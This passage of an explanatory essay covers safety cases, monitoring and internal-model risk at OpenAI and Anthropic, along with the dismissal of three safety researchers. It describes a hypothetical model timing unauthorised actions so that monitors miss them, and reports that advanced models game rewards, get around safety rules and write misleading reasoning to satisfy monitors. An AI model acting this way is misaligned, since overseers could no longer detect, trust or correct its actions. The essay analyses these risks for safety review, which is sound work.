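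An example with invented numbers shows why the rest is difficult. OpenAI wants to argue that its employees can safely use Heron for programming. Staff estimate that Heron attempts something seriously unauthorised in one task out of 10,000, and that the monitors miss one attempt in 100. If both estimates are right and the two are independent, the monitors miss an attempt in one task out of a million, or about once every ten days at 100,000 tasks a day.

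Testers would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the first estimate is not too low. That is expensive but possible. The greater problem is that the estimates may not be independent. A model that has learned to hide its intentions may make the same number of attempts, but choose moments when the monitors are likely to miss them. If they miss half, Heron takes five unauthorised actions a day undetected instead of one every ten days, even though each estimate looked acceptable when staff tested it separately.

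Aircraft engineers also worry about failures that happen together, but an engine part can't recognise an inspection and behave differently, as an AI model might. OpenAI says it is also cautious because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. An argument written for GPT-6 Astra might therefore need new evidence for its successor, as GPT-6.1 Astra's scores suggest.

Even an incomplete safety case could improve a launch review. If its writers have to state that their argument depends on monitors catching 99% of attempts, a reviewer knows which number to challenge.

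### The dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in one week in October 2026. Jasmine Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases. Tomek Korbak had studied how well people can monitor a model through its written reasoning, and was the technical contact for METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had worked on alignment evaluations, the kind of test that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

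In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council the following week. They denied leaking information for a news article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni said their contacts with outside groups were part of their jobs and followed the rules at the time, some of which the company was still writing. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove that access, opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported this within minutes.

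The letter is one side of an employment dispute, told by people with reputations to protect. OpenAI holds secrets that rivals and governments would like to have, and it must be able to dismiss employees who mishandle them. But several of the letter's claims are easy to check. The IT department should have a record of Wang's request, and Balesni's managers would know whether he had told them about his outside work, as he says he did.

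The researchers worried mainly about the effect on colleagues. They argued that employees will stop talking frankly to outside experts if conduct that was normal one month can get someone fired the next. That would weaken reviews even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because a cautious employee can't tell which conversation was the offence. They asked the company to write clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

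They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to restrict outside evaluators. On 12 September, Altman had promised evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI did not end its relationship with METR, which is part of the pilot programme announced in November, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the access appeared much more restricted than Altman had promised. OpenAI's published rules for the pilot have a section on evaluators' discussions with employees, which at least addresses the request for clarity.

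Members of Congress have asked questions about the dismissed staff. The most useful answers would identify which rule each person allegedly broke and when OpenAI adopted it. Congress can also ask for documents, which the three researchers no longer have.

### Models that may never be released

Some people at both OpenAI and Anthropic now doubt that their companies' strongest models can be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the companies had models far more powerful than those on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

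The sources described two technical worries. The first is that models trained by reinforcement learning get better at earning rewards by cheating, including by getting around safety rules. The second is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. The second problem directly threatens the new reviews, because OpenAI judges whether employees can monitor a model partly by its written reasoning.

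Two dozen sources is a large number for a story about secret work, but readers can't tell how many work at each company or have used the models. People who are content with the safety work also have less reason to call a reporter. Some evidence comes from named people. Korbak and his colleagues say in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower development, and Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

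Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profit. By contrast, some of Anthropic's investors had wanted Amodei to talk less about danger, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), though another investor found the company's warnings credible.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic mentioned its own delay in pretraining and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility begins in training and includes how its own staff use a model.

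Anthropic is right about this, though the argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models. OpenAI's July attack and its September pause both involved models that no customer could use. Employees can still use a powerful unreleased model, and it can do harm on the company's own computers. Withholding a model from the public therefore removes one set of risks, mainly misuse by strangers, but leaves the risk that the model acts against its makers.

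Internal use has advantages for safety. A company knows who its employees are, can monitor everything they do with a model, and can cut off their access without breaking a contract. But outsiders have little chance to study the model, and the company may never publish a system card for it. The company would also have abilities that nobody else has. Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and a company could also use such a model to design its successor.

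Some people Mills interviewed favour a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models in-house and sell products based on them for science, mathematics or office work. Reviewers would then need to decide how much access to a model a company can sell before that counts as releasing it. A customer who receives only a finished proof can do little harm with the model that produced it, but one who can set the model to work for a week on any problem she likes has nearly everything a release would have given her.
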